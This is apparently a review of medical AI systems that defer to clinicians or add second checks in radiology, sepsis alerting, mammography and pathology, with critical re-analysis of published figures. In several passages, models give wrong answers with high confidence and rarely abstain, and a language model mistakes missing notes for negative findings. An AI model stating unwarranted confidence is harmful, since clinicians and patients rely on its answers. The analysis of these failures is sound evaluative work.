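Taking a vote among several vision-language models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on 100 medical images of unusual anatomy and 100 matching images of typical anatomy. They asked simple questions, such as how many kidneys the patient has.

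The models' average accuracy fell from 71% on typical anatomy to 28% on unusual anatomy, where three medical students averaged 83%. Depending on the model, 41% to 95% of the errors on unusual anatomy were answers that would have been right for a typical patient. For example, when a patient's two kidneys had fused into one, the models answered "two" 96% of the time. A majority vote among the models would nearly always get that question wrong, and their agreement would make the answer look reliable.

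Larger versions of one model family did no better on unusual anatomy, and longer reasoning made little difference for GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet or Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the leading models could answer "Unsure", they did so for only 2.5% of the unusual images. These were 2025 models, and the test covered anatomy rather than disease, so the rates may not hold for newer models or for a hospital's own uncertain scans. Before relying on a panel of models, a hospital should still measure how often they make the same mistake.

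### RadLE 2.0 and the option to say "I don't know"

Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE) is a test of difficult diagnoses from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India. In September 2025, the best model was right about 30% of the time on the first version of the test. By 20 November, Gemini 3.0 Pro had reached 51%, compared with 45% for radiology trainees and 83% for board-certified radiologists, according to *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025).

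Version 2.0, from 2026, also tests whether a model leaves a case to a radiologist when it should. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports results for 16 models on 200 cases. For each case, a model gives a diagnosis with a confidence from 0 to 4, or answers "I don't know". A high-confidence diagnosis earns full points if it is correct and loses the same number if it is wrong, while "I don't know" scores zero.

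Under this rule, a confident answer gains points on average only if it has more than a 50% chance of being right. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. The gap was much smaller on accuracy alone, where Gemini 3 Pro led the models and came close to the radiologists. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at identifying which cases to hand over. The open-weight and specialized medical models attempted nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with medium or high confidence. The CRASH Lab team says several models would have scored much higher if they had declined to answer more often.

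A high RadLE score doesn't guarantee well-calibrated confidence. If the points for intermediate levels rise in proportion to the stated confidence, a model that is right 55% of the time does best by always claiming full confidence. RadLE also tests diagnosis of unusually hard cases, whereas a second reader in an audit has to confirm or reject a specific call. RadLE's results are most relevant to whether a model will decline to answer when it can't judge a case, which is useful when a hospital sends it only doubtful cases.

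### Checking only the uncertain X-rays

Running several models on every scan costs time and computing power, so some systems ask for a second opinion only when the first answer is uncertain. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *AT-CXR*, described one in August 2025 for finding pulmonary edema on chest X-rays. It works in up to four steps:

1. A classifier called RexNet-150 reads the X-ray, and a separate program measures how unusual the image is. The system accepts the classifier's answer if its confidence is at least 0.60 and the image isn't among the most unusual 5%, judged against a reference set.
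2. Otherwise, the classifier reads slightly altered copies of the X-ray. The system accepts the answer if the average score is high enough and the scores vary little.
3. If they don't pass, four classifiers vote, one of which is RexNet-150 again. The system accepts an answer that at least three of them share.
4. If there is no such majority, GPT-4.1-mini, a vision-language model, suggests an answer and the system sends the case to a clinician.

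One version follows these steps in a fixed order. In the other, GPT-4.1-mini also chooses which check to run next. The team tested both on 1,000 X-rays, half of them with edema. The error counts are approximate because they are calculated from precision and recall averaged over five rounds of testing.

| System | Accuracy | False positives (of 500) | Missed edema (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RexNet-150 alone | 86.2% | 59 | 79 |
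| EfficientNet-V2, the best single classifier | 87.8% | 55 | 65 |
| AT-CXR, fixed order | 93.8% | 19 | 36 |
| AT-CXR, order chosen by GPT-4.1-mini | 95.3% | 16 | 31 |

Both kinds of error fell. The accuracy figures cover all 1,000 X-rays, using the suggested answer for each case that would go to a clinician, so the improvement didn't come from leaving out difficult cases. GPT-4.1-mini's suggestions probably explain little of the gain, because on its own it was right only 79.8% of the time.

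The size of the improvement is hard to explain. AT-CXR can't correct errors that it accepts at the first step. When the team ranked the X-rays by RexNet-150's confidence, the top 80% still contained about 73 errors per 1,000 X-rays, yet the better version of AT-CXR made only 47 errors in total. That version must therefore have rechecked many X-rays on which the classifier was fairly confident. Li and colleagues don't report how many X-rays reached each step, or how accurate a simple vote of the four classifiers would have been across all the X-rays, so the gain could come mostly from the vote, with little benefit from choosing the uncertain cases.

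The running times give a rough upper limit on how many cases the fixed-order version set aside. That version took 1.5 seconds per X-ray on average, and GPT-4.1-mini took 4.6 seconds to read one. Even if every other step took no time, no more than a third of the X-rays could have reached the final step.

These results also come from a balanced test set. If only 5% of X-rays showed edema and the better version kept the same error rates, about 39% of its positive predictions would be false.

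### Asking the same model to look again

In *EVADE* (August 2026), Raiaan and Fahad asked a model for a second opinion on its own answers. They used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the models that found no collapsed lungs in Kale and Bajwa's tests. The model first answers a question about the whole image. If its confidence is too low, it picks the region most relevant to the question and answers again from an enlarged view. The system accepts the answer if the two match and at least one has high enough confidence. If they differ, the model tries a third time with both views. If confidence is still too low, the system gives no answer.

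The team compared EVADE with direct answers and four other methods on three public sets of questions about medical images. The other methods were step-by-step reasoning, taking the most common of several sampled answers, asking the model to check its own answer, and withholding low-confidence answers. EVADE reduced calibration error by 23% to 45% compared with direct answers, and Raiaan and Fahad describe it as the only method that improved reliability while preserving accuracy.

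The effect on wrong answers was less impressive. This table compares direct answers with EVADE, per 100 questions.

| Question set | Left unanswered | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD (radiology) | 3 | 74 → 70 | 26 → 27 |
| SLAKE (radiology) | 15 | 71 → 57 | 29 → 28 |
| PathVQA (pathology) | 30 | 64 → 49 | 36 → 22 |

On SLAKE, EVADE gave 14 fewer right answers and only about one fewer wrong answer. Leaving the same number of questions unanswered at random would have removed about four wrong answers. On PathVQA, EVADE gave 14 fewer wrong answers, somewhat better than the reduction of about 11 expected by chance, but it also gave 15 fewer right ones. On VQA-RAD, wrong answers rose slightly. EVADE therefore mostly set cases aside, and a clinician would have to answer them.

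Having the model look more closely at the image contributed little. On SLAKE, the regions it chose overlapped with the relevant anatomy more than twice as much as random regions did. But when Raiaan and Fahad replaced them with random regions, the calibration error hardly changed (0.282 to 0.275). They conclude that a model of this size can find the relevant part of an image but can't use it to correct its answer.

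## Language models that read the notes of uncertain sepsis cases

Having a second model read doctors' and nurses' notes can add new evidence, unlike having a model re-examine the same image. The University of California San Diego (UCSD) uses notes this way in its emergency departments. Its primary model, COMPOSER, predicts sepsis from structured data such as vital signs and laboratory results. When COMPOSER's score is uncertain, a language model reads the patient's notes and helps decide whether a nurse gets an alert.

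### Why false sepsis alerts are costly

Antibiotics and fluids work best early in sepsis, so many hospitals run software that warns staff about patients at risk. But heart failure, internal bleeding, a blood clot in the lung and many other conditions can produce measurements that look like sepsis. A false alert takes up a nurse's time and can lead to needless tests and antibiotics. Frequent false alerts also make staff more likely to ignore real ones.

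TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* describes an extreme example from October 2026. Researchers tested a children's sepsis model from Epic, a large electronic records vendor, on 166,943 emergency visits. The model detected only 36% of the 189 sepsis cases and raised about 32 false alerts for each correct one, a positive predictive value of 3%.

### COMPOSER's hourly scores and "indeterminate" cases

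Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues introduced COMPOSER in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (2021). It estimates a patient's sepsis risk every hour from 40 variables, such as temperature, white-cell count and age, and gives older measurements less weight.

Before COMPOSER gives a score, it uses conformal prediction to check whether the patient's data resemble its training data. It compares them with two reference sets, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it, and calculates for each set

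p = (reference cases at least as unusual as the new one) / (all reference cases)

If p is 0.05 or less for both sets, COMPOSER marks the hour "indeterminate" and gives no score. A data-entry error, too many missing tests or an unfamiliar kind of patient can cause this. An indeterminate case differs from a low-confidence case, which does get a score.

The team trained COMPOSER at UCSD and tested it there and at Emory University Hospital, on data from 515,720 patients in total. In emergency departments, its AUROC for sepsis was 0.938 to 0.945. It marked 14% to 16% of the hours without sepsis as indeterminate, compared with 7% to 10% of the hours with it. Across the test groups, a median of 1.1% of patients with sepsis had every relevant hour marked indeterminate.

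In Emory's emergency department, COMPOSER raised 78% fewer false alarms than a simpler network. Yet its positive predictive value was 13.4%, almost the same as the simpler network's 13.0%. Unless the team counted alarms differently for the two measures, correct alarms must have fallen by nearly the same percentage as false ones.

### Deaths before and after COMPOSER

UCSD turned on COMPOSER's alerts in two emergency departments in December 2022. A nurse who opens the chart of a high-risk patient sees the alert and can answer that no infection is suspected, that treatment is under way, or that the nurse will notify a doctor immediately. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compares 5,065 patients with sepsis from before the launch with 1,152 from the five months after it.

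In-hospital mortality fell from 10.3% to 9.5%. The team's statistical model predicted that it would have risen to 11.4% without the alerts, so they estimate a reduction of 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5). More than half of that reduction is the predicted rise that didn't happen, so the estimate depends on the prediction. The study had no comparison hospital without the alerts over the same months, and the fall was significant at only one of the two sites. Boussina and colleagues also didn't study patients without sepsis, whom false alerts can harm.

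### How COMPOSER-LLM decides

Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, added the language model. They lowered COMPOSER's threshold from 0.6 to 0.5 to catch more cases, then used the notes to limit the extra false alerts. The new system, COMPOSER-LLM, works as follows:

1. COMPOSER scores the patient every hour. A score above 0.75 triggers an alert whatever the notes contain, and a score below 0.5 triggers nothing.
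2. For a score between 0.5 and 0.75, the system searches the notes for 51 signs, symptoms and test results, such as fever, jaundice or a raised lactate level. For each one, it retrieves the five most relevant passages and asks the language model Mixtral 8x7B whether the sign is present. It asks three times and takes the majority answer.
3. A calculator uses the answers to rank 19 conditions by likelihood: severe sepsis and 18 that can resemble it.
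4. The system sends an alert if severe sepsis is among the top five conditions and the language model has found a "suspicion of bacterial infection".

The calculator uses Bayes' rule:

P(D | signs) = P(D) × P(sign 1 | D) × P(sign 2 | D) × … / P(signs)

where D is a condition. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the signs occur independently among patients with the same condition, which is rarely true. The team also tuned the probabilities to improve the predictions, so they aren't realistic frequencies. In a simpler version that considers only sepsis, the probability of low blood pressure in a patient with sepsis is set at 5%, as is that of a fast heartbeat, though both are typical signs. The ranking may still be useful, but a doctor shouldn't read the results as the patient's real chances of having each condition.

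The language model extracts facts, and the calculator makes the diagnosis. When the team instead asked Mixtral directly whether each uncertain patient had sepsis, sensitivity was only 34.4% and positive predictive value was 35.1%. Mixtral is now an old model, and a current one might do much better.

### How much came from the threshold and how much from the notes

The team describes its evaluation as covering 2,500 encounters (emergency visits), but the main results come only from those between October and December 2023. *A Prospective Comparison of Large Language Models for Early Prediction of Sepsis*, a companion paper by Shashikumar and Nemati, reports 1,320 encounters in that period, 16.3% of them with sepsis. COMPOSER-LLM had a sensitivity of 72.1%, a positive predictive value of 52.9% and 0.0087 false alarms per patient-hour. In a unit with 20 such patients, that is about four false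 alarms a day, compared with about 18 for COMPOSER alone at its old threshold.

Shashikumar and colleagues show the results for COMPOSER alone at a threshold of 0.5 only in a graph, but readers can estimate them because the test included only patients who scored above 0.5 at least once. At that threshold, COMPOSER alone would have raised an alert for essentially all of these patients, with a sensitivity near 100% and a positive predictive value near 16%.

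The table adds results from the *Supplementary Material for COMPOSER-LLM* for other score ranges. The last two columns are calculated from the sensitivity and the positive predictive value.

| System | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Missed, per 100 patients with sepsis | False positives, per 100 patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPOSER alone, threshold 0.5 | about 100% | about 16% | about 0 | about 510 |
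| COMPOSER alone, threshold 0.6 | 72.9% | 22.6% | 27 | 250 |
| Notes checked for scores of 0.5 to 0.6 | 82.5% | 24.9% | 18 | 249 |
| Notes checked for scores of 0.5 to 0.75 (COMPOSER-LLM) | 72.1% | 52.9% | 28 | 64 |
| Notes checked for scores of 0.5 to 0.8 | 65.1% | 64.5% | 35 | 36 |

Compared with COMPOSER at its old threshold, COMPOSER-LLM produced 74% fewer false positives but missed slightly more patients with sepsis. The lower threshold let the system find about 10 more patients per 100 when it checked the notes only for scores of 0.5 to 0.6. But when it also checked the notes for scores of 0.6 to 0.75, it suppressed correct alerts for about 10 others, which left sensitivity nearly unchanged.

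A stricter threshold alone couldn't have achieved this. Every version with an upper limit of 0.75 sends an alert for any score above it. One of these versions, which asked Mixtral for a diagnosis, found only 34.4% of patients with sepsis, so COMPOSER alone with a threshold of 0.75 would have found at most 34.4%. The notes seem to contain evidence that is missing from the score, and an auxiliary model needs such evidence to do better than a new threshold.

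The size of the benefit is less certain because of how the team counted errors. For a patient with sepsis, an alert counted as correct if sepsis ranked among the five most likely conditions. For a patient without sepsis, an alert counted as false only if sepsis ranked first. If sepsis ranked second to fifth for a patient who didn't have it, that patient could trigger a false alert in actual use that the test didn't count.

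This may explain a surprisingly good result in the table. For every 100 patients with sepsis, about 260 patients without it had a highest score between 0.5 and 0.6. Checking the notes in that range recovered 10 patients with sepsis and added almost no false positives, so the check would have had to reject nearly all of the 260.

The simpler version that considers only sepsis doesn't rank conditions, so this scoring rule can't inflate its results. It had the same sensitivity, 72.1%, but a positive predictive value of 31.9%, or about 154 false positives per 100 patients with sepsis, which is still 38% fewer than COMPOSER alone at 0.6. The full version's true benefit could lie anywhere between the two versions' measured results, or the ranking could really be as much better as it appears.

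The choice of language model made little difference in the simpler version. Shashikumar and Nemati replaced Mixtral with Llama-3 8B, a model about a sixth of the size, and got a sensitivity of 70.3% and a positive predictive value of 32.5%. The computer that ran it cost $1.21 an hour instead of $5.67.

### The silent run and the review of false positives

From May 1 to June 15, 2024, the team ran COMPOSER-LLM on live data without showing anyone its alerts. Of the 754 encounters that met its criteria, 139 involved sepsis. COMPOSER alone and COMPOSER-LLM had the same sensitivity, 70.8%, so each found about 98 of the 139 cases and missed about 41. COMPOSER-LLM reduced false positives from about 290 to about 70 and raised positive predictive value from 25.1% to 58.2%. The results held up even though some notes were unfinished when the language model read them. The team doesn't describe a different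 scoring rule for this test.

Two physicians on the team then reviewed the records of 50 patients with false-positive alerts. They agreed that 31 (62%) had a suspected bacterial infection at the time. In the blog post *COMPOSER-LLM*, the team argues that counting such alerts as useful raises the "effective" positive predictive value above 80%.

That figure is too favorable. For scores between 0.5 and 0.75, the system sends an alert only if the language model finds a suspected infection, so many of its false positives will involve a suspected infection by design. The paper's abstract also says these patients had bacterial infections, but the reviewers judged only whether one was suspected. If the treating doctor already suspected one, the alert may have added nothing. The reviewers, two physicians who were also authors of the paper, didn't review COMPOSER's own false positives for comparison.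 In the preprint, Shashikumar and colleagues disclose that two of them co-founded Healcisio, a company set up to sell such tools.

### What happened when clinicians saw the alerts

UCSD replaced COMPOSER with COMPOSER-LLM in August 2024. A conference abstract from May 2026, *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance*, compares the eight months after the switch with the 20 months before it. The team doesn't seem to have published a full paper on this comparison by early December 2026.

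The main measure was how often clinicians answered an alert with "no infection suspected". The share fell from 25–30% to 18–22%, and the estimated drop was 5% to 15% after adjusting for season, patient volume and other illnesses. The median time to antibiotics fell from 140 minutes to 112, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The slowest quarter of patients waited at least 280 minutes, up from 249. The abstract concludes the change didn't delay antibiotics, but gives no confidence interval that would rule out a delay. It reports no deaths, organ damage or other patient outcomes.

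The number of alerts in live use is harder to reconcile with the silent run, in which COMPOSER-LLM would have sent 57% fewer alerts than COMPOSER. The abstract reports 2,539 alerts in the 20 months before the change and 1,978 in the eight months after it, a rise from about 127 a month to about 247. At those rates, clinicians dismissed roughly 32 to 38 alerts a month before the change and 45 to 54 after it, so the number of unwelcome alerts seems to have risen even though their share fell.

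False alerts that the earlier tests didn't count, busier departments, or a different way of counting could each explain part of the increase. Boussina and colleagues reported 235 alerts a month in COMPOSER's first five months, nearly as many as COMPOSER-LLM sent. Even compared with that figure, there is no sign of the large drop expected from the silent run.

Another change overlapped with the last months of the comparison and could have affected how quickly patients got antibiotics. In a trial that began in December 2024, half of the doctors in the same two departments received quick feedback on their sepsis care, based on a language model's reading of the records (*Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*, Boussina, Allison and colleagues, 2026). Doctors who got the feedback followed the standard treatment rules for 82.9% of patients,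 compared with 70.1% for the others, with no significant difference in deaths.

### Which missed cases the notes can recover

COMPOSER-LLM can recover a missed case only if the score lies between 0.5 and 0.6, where COMPOSER alone raised no alert. Even in that range, for every 100 patients with sepsis, it found only about 10 of the 27 that COMPOSER had missed. The language model doesn't read the notes of patients who never score above 0.5. The reported sensitivity of 72.1% also excludes these patients, so the system's sensitivity among all patients with sepsis must be lower, unless every one of them scored above 0.5 at some point.

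The published rule also doesn't cover indeterminate hours. The system uses COMPOSER's score to decide whether to read the notes, and an indeterminate hour has no score. Yet patients with unusual or missing measurements might benefit most from having their notes read.

Reading the notes can't prevent false alerts with scores above 0.75. For every 100 patients with sepsis, raising this upper limit to 0.8 would remove about 28 of the 64 remaining false positives but add 7 missed cases. The change would be worthwhile only if a missed case did less than four times as much harm as a false alert, which is unlikely for sepsis.

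### Late and incomplete notes

In the test on past records, the language model could start only after certain notes were available, such as the emergency doctor's note or a scan report. COMPOSER alone would send an alert as soon as a patient scored 0.65, but COMPOSER-LLM has to wait for these notes. The wait matters because sepsis began a median of only 3.2 hours after triage in the 2023 patients and 2.3 hours after triage in the silent run.

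The accuracy figures don't reflect this delay, because an alert at any time in the 48 hours before sepsis began counted as correct. A delay won't harm every patient equally. HealthDay's *NEWS2 scores can ID patients with suspected sepsis needing timely treatment* (2026) describes a nine-hospital study in which a score based mainly on vital signs identified the patients for whom late antibiotics were associated with more deaths. A hospital could let alerts for high-risk patients through before a note exists and accept more false positives.

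In live use, the system also reads unfinished notes, and it can mistake missing information for a negative finding. In one published example, Mixtral answered "No" when asked about a positive blood culture because the note had no information about one. A note that omits the signs of infection could therefore lead the system to suppress a correct alert.

The language model's output can also be contradictory. In an example from Shashikumar and Nemati, Mixtral's output stated that a patient had neither low blood pressure nor a fast heartbeat, then listed both as evidence of organ dysfunction. Two physicians on the team checked the outputs for 50 patients and found no significant fabrications, but a sample that small could easily miss a rare error.

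### Notes that already contain the doctor's suspicion

If a doctor has written "suspected sepsis", the language model can confirm the alert by repeating the doctor's own suspicion. In one published example, Mixtral flagged a possible infection partly because a urinary infection was already suspected. In another, it cited fever, a high white-cell count and worsening pain in the side, which could help even if nobody had yet connected them.

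The doctor's suspicion also affects the reference standard. To count as having sepsis, a patient needed signs of organ dysfunction, a blood culture and at least four days of intravenous antibiotics. Doctors order the culture and the antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so a note that records the suspicion helps predict the label. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognized or treated would count as not having sepsis, and a correct alert for that patient would count as a false positive.

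Another of the team's analyses suggests that knowing a doctor suspects an infection is about as informative as everything the language model extracts from the notes. Among patients for whom doctors had already ordered a blood culture and antibiotics, COMPOSER alone had a positive predictive value of 55.4%, slightly higher than COMPOSER-LLM's 52.9% among all patients. COMPOSER-LLM reached 80.1% among patients with those orders, so the notes did add information beyond the orders, though the scoring rule may have raised that figure. A warning would be most useful for patients whose doctors don't yet suspect an infection, but Shashikumar and colleagues don't give separate results for them.

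This also makes the fall in "no infection suspected" answers less impressive, because clinicians will disagree less often with an alert that appears only after someone has recorded a suspicion of infection. Suchi Saria, who developed a competing alert that the FDA cleared in May 2026, argued in a Johns Hopkins news release that screening has to come before suspicion to gain time, according to HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026). Saria has an interest in the comparison, but the argument applies to any system that relies on doctors' notes.

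A hospital can test for the problem by comparing when each alert fired with when clinicians first showed signs of recognizing sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) reports such a test of Epic's newer adult model at four health systems. Among correct alerts, the median lead over clinicians ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours. When measured against signs of clinician recognition, such as antibiotic orders, the model's AUROC was 0.80 to 0.90, only slightly below its usual level. The same analysis of COMPOSER-LLM would show how many of its alerts come before clinicians recognize sepsis.

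### A similar check on blood-clot alerts

Language models have also screened alerts for other conditions. *Large Language Models in Critical Care Medicine*, a review, describes a tool by Savage and colleagues that screens alerts reminding doctors to prescribe drugs against blood clots in the legs. The tool reduced unnecessary alerts by 20% on archived intensive-care records. Doctors choose whether to give these drugs, so the notes may state why a patient shouldn't have them. For sepsis, the model must instead look for signs of a condition that the doctor may not have recognized yet.

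## Sending uncertain cases to clinicians

Some of the information a language model adds by reading a doctor's notes is the doctor's own judgement. A hospital can also get that judgement directly through deferral, in which the primary model classifies only the cases it is confident about and sends the rest to clinicians.

The time saved by sending only uncertain cases to clinicians depends on who would otherwise read the rest. In much of Europe, two radiologists read every screening mammogram, so letting the model decide confident cases by itself frees a lot of their time. Where a radiologist reads every scan anyway, as with emergency head scans, deferral saves no reading time, and its only effect is that the radiologist doesn't see the model's answer on uncertain scans.

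The number of deferred cases also depends on the method. In *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022) compared two methods of diagnosing fluid around the lungs. The method that accounted for the model's uncertainty sent 36% of patients to experts, compared with 69% for the other, at the same F1 score of 0.96.

### How CoDoC chooses the cases to defer

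A cut-off based only on the model's confidence doesn't account for whether clinicians do any better on the same cases. CoDoC, a system from Google, also uses clinicians' past performance. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens et al., 2022; final version in *Nature Medicine*, 2023) describes the method. For each past case, CoDoC needs the model's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis, for example from a biopsy, but not the images or access to the primary model's internals.

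The hospital chooses a weight λ between 0 and 1, and CoDoC looks for the range of scores to defer that maximizes

λ × sensitivity + (1 − λ) × specificity

If the model would call a case positive, deferring it changes the result only when the clinician disagrees. CoDoC therefore defers positive calls with score z if

(1 − λ) × N(z, healthy) > λ × N(z, diseased)

where N(z, healthy) is the share of all healthy patients who have that score and whom clinicians called negative, and N(z, diseased) is the same for diseased patients. For negative calls, the rule works the other way round and uses the clinicians' positive opinions.

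Suppose λ is 0.5 and clinicians have already read the invented cohort. Among the 500 uncertain positives, they correctly cleared 270 of the 300 healthy patients and wrongly cleared 20 of the 200 diseased ones. Deferring this group would raise specificity by 3 percentage points (270 of 9,000) and lower sensitivity by 2 (20 of 1,000), so CoDoC defers it. Among the 940 confident positives, clinicians cleared 216 of the 240 healthy patients and 35 of the 700 diseased ones. Deferring this group would raise specificity by 2.4 points but lower sensitivity by 3.5, so CoDoC keeps the model's answers, including the 240 false positives.

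When the past data include few cancers, a handful of cases can shift the edges of the range. CoDoC reduces this problem by smoothing the distributions of scores before comparing them. Smoothing gave nearly the same results as a direct search for the best cut-offs on large data sets, and better results on the smallest one.

### CoDoC in breast and tuberculosis screening

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on past mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had breast cancer confirmed within 39 months.

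| Arrangement | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human reads per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two readers, with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| CoDoC, deferring to two readers | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |
| CoDoC, deferring to one reader | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |

CoDoC's headline result was a 25% reduction in false positives compared with double reading, with no more missed cancers and two-thirds fewer human reads. The specificities in the preprint imply a smaller reduction in false positives of about 20%, from roughly 990 to 790.

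The cheapest version, which defers to a single reader, involves a bigger trade-off. The preprint describes it as more accurate than double reading, but its sensitivity was 3.2 points lower, which means about 13 more missed cancers and about 100 fewer false positives.

For tuberculosis, the team used chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka, Bangladesh, and five commercial AI products. The task was to decide who needed a laboratory test. With three of the products, CoDoC reduced false positives by 5% to 15% at similar sensitivity, and a radiologist had to read about one X-ray in three or four.

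The other two products were much better than the radiologists. To test whether any deferral rule based on their scores could help, the team let CoDoC use up to ten separate score ranges and fitted them directly to the test cases. Even with that unfair advantage, CoDoC barely improved on the AI alone. A hospital can run the same check on its own past cases before it sets up deferral.

All these results come from simulations on past cases, and *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) describes the research as purely theoretical. When CoDoC deferred a case, the team looked up what the clinicians had decided at the time. This assumes that clinicians would make the same decisions if they knew the AI had passed the case to them.

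### Dutch mammograms that AI would read alone

A Dutch team led by Sarah Verboom simulated a similar arrangement with a measure of uncertainty instead of clinicians' past decisions. The Radiological Society of North America summarizes the study in a press release, *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025). The team used half of 41,469 screening examinations to set the cut-offs and the other half to test them. If the AI was certain, it alone decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. Otherwise, two radiologists read the mammogram as usual.

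The AI's predictions were certain for 38% of examinations. Sending the rest to clinicians gave a recall rate of 23.6 per 1,000 examinations, compared with 23.9 for ordinary double reading, and a detection rate of 6.6 cancers per 1,000, compared with 6.7. The AI distinguished cancers from healthy cases much better when its predictions were certain (AUC 0.96) than when they were uncertain (0.87).

The strategy would have missed one cancer that the original screening found, an early-stage tumor in a 52-year-old woman. The first radiologist had also missed it, but the second found it.

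### Germany's mammography "safety net"

The largest study of real-world use is from Germany. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and either could choose to use Vara MG, a commercial viewer whose AI sorts examinations into three groups.

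| Group | Share of examinations read with AI | What the radiologist sees |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 59.4% | A "normal" tag in the worklist |
| Unclassified | 39.1% | Nothing |
| Suspicious | 1.5% | An alert, but only after calling the examination normal |

The alert, which its makers call a safety net, marks the suspicious region and prompts the radiologist to reconsider. It appears only after the first reading, so the AI can't influence that reading.

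At least one radiologist used the AI viewer for 260,739 women. The AI classed 3,959 of their examinations as suspicious, and an alert appeared for 2,233. Radiologists changed their assessment in 1,077 cases, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or one cancer for every 11 alerts. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed. But two radiologists read each woman's examination, so the other one might have caught some of them.

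The safety net uses the AI's most confident positive calls to recover cancers that a radiologist missed, so the 204 cancers are not evidence that a radiologist auditing the AI's uncertain negatives would recover findings the AI missed. Vara MG's unclassified examinations can't be audited this way because it makes no prediction for them.

Radiologists using the viewer found 20 cancers in examinations that the AI had tagged as normal. The AI had missed these cancers with high confidence, so they fell outside any uncertain band. Radiologists found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 normal-tagged examinations when at least one of them used the AI viewer, and 0.23 per 1,000 when neither did. The tag may have made some cancers easier to overlook, but the numbers are so small that chance could explain the difference. Radiologists also recalled slightly more of the normal-tagged women when they used the viewer,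 which doesn't suggest careless reading.

Readers may reject a correct alert even after a second look. The German radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, and it will take two to three years of follow-up to learn how many of those women had cancer. In a simulated review of British mammograms, the specialists who settled disagreements sometimes overruled the AI when it had correctly detected cancer, according to Google's *How AI can improve breast cancer detection in the UK*.

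### How the German study formed its groups

Eisemann and colleagues estimate that screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The safety net's 204 cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women, so they could account for most of the increase. The estimated recall rate was 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it.

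These estimates depend on statistical adjustment because the study did not assign women to groups at random. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer, and could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read the normal-tagged examinations in the AI viewer and then switched to their old software for the rest, which put more of the examinations likely to show cancer in the group without AI.

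The team had to change its analysis plan to give more weight to examinations that were about equally likely to end up in either group, based on who read them and whether the AI had tagged them as normal. Before this adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, and the recall rate was higher with AI (44.5 compared with 38.4). The adjusted results held up in several checks, including one in which a made-up intervention correctly showed almost no effect. A randomized trial would still be more convincing.

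More than half of the estimated gain came from ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of breast cancer that may never become invasive. Its detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. The rate for invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2, an increase that could be due to chance. Some of the additional diagnoses may therefore lead to unnecessary treatment.

### Second reviews of breast biopsies

AI can also check a pathologist's negative results. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated this with a model called BRAVE in *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility*. Before breast surgery, pathologists test a small biopsy for estrogen receptors, which help determine the treatment. The tumor removed in surgery sometimes tests positive after a negative biopsy. BRAVE scored the negative biopsies, and those with scores above a cut-off would go back to a pathologist.

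With the chosen cut-off, 74 biopsies (35.7%) needed a second review. They included 22 of the 50 missed positives, a *rescue rate* of 44.0%, or one for every 3.4 reviews. Missed positives were common in this pool, which held about 207 biopsies, judging by the percentage. A random 74 would therefore have included about 18 missed positives, only about four fewer than BRAVE's score found.

The simulation also counts every flagged case as corrected. But if a biopsy is negative because the needle sampled a part of the tumor without the receptors, a pathologist who looks at the same tissue again might reach the same answer.

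The team then fixed the cut-offs and ran BRAVE on new patients at three hospitals without affecting their care. For Ki67, a marker of how fast a tumor is growing, it flagged 75% of the missed positives and required 2.2 reviews for each one it caught. For estrogen receptors, it flagged all the missed positives but required 8 reviews for each. The samples were small, and the Ki67 statistics are consistent with only eight missed cases in total.

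The same study shows how a cut-off for confident cases can fail on new patients. Xu and colleagues chose a BRAVE score below which no biopsies in their development data were malignant. Among new patients, 4.7% of the biopsies below that score were malignant. They describe these cases as safely excluded from review, which is hard to accept for a cancer diagnosis.

A related model for lung tissue did better with its confident *positive* calls. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cut-offs could have avoided an additional review for 68.8% of biopsies, with a positive predictive value of 100%.

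### What clinicians do when the AI withholds its answer

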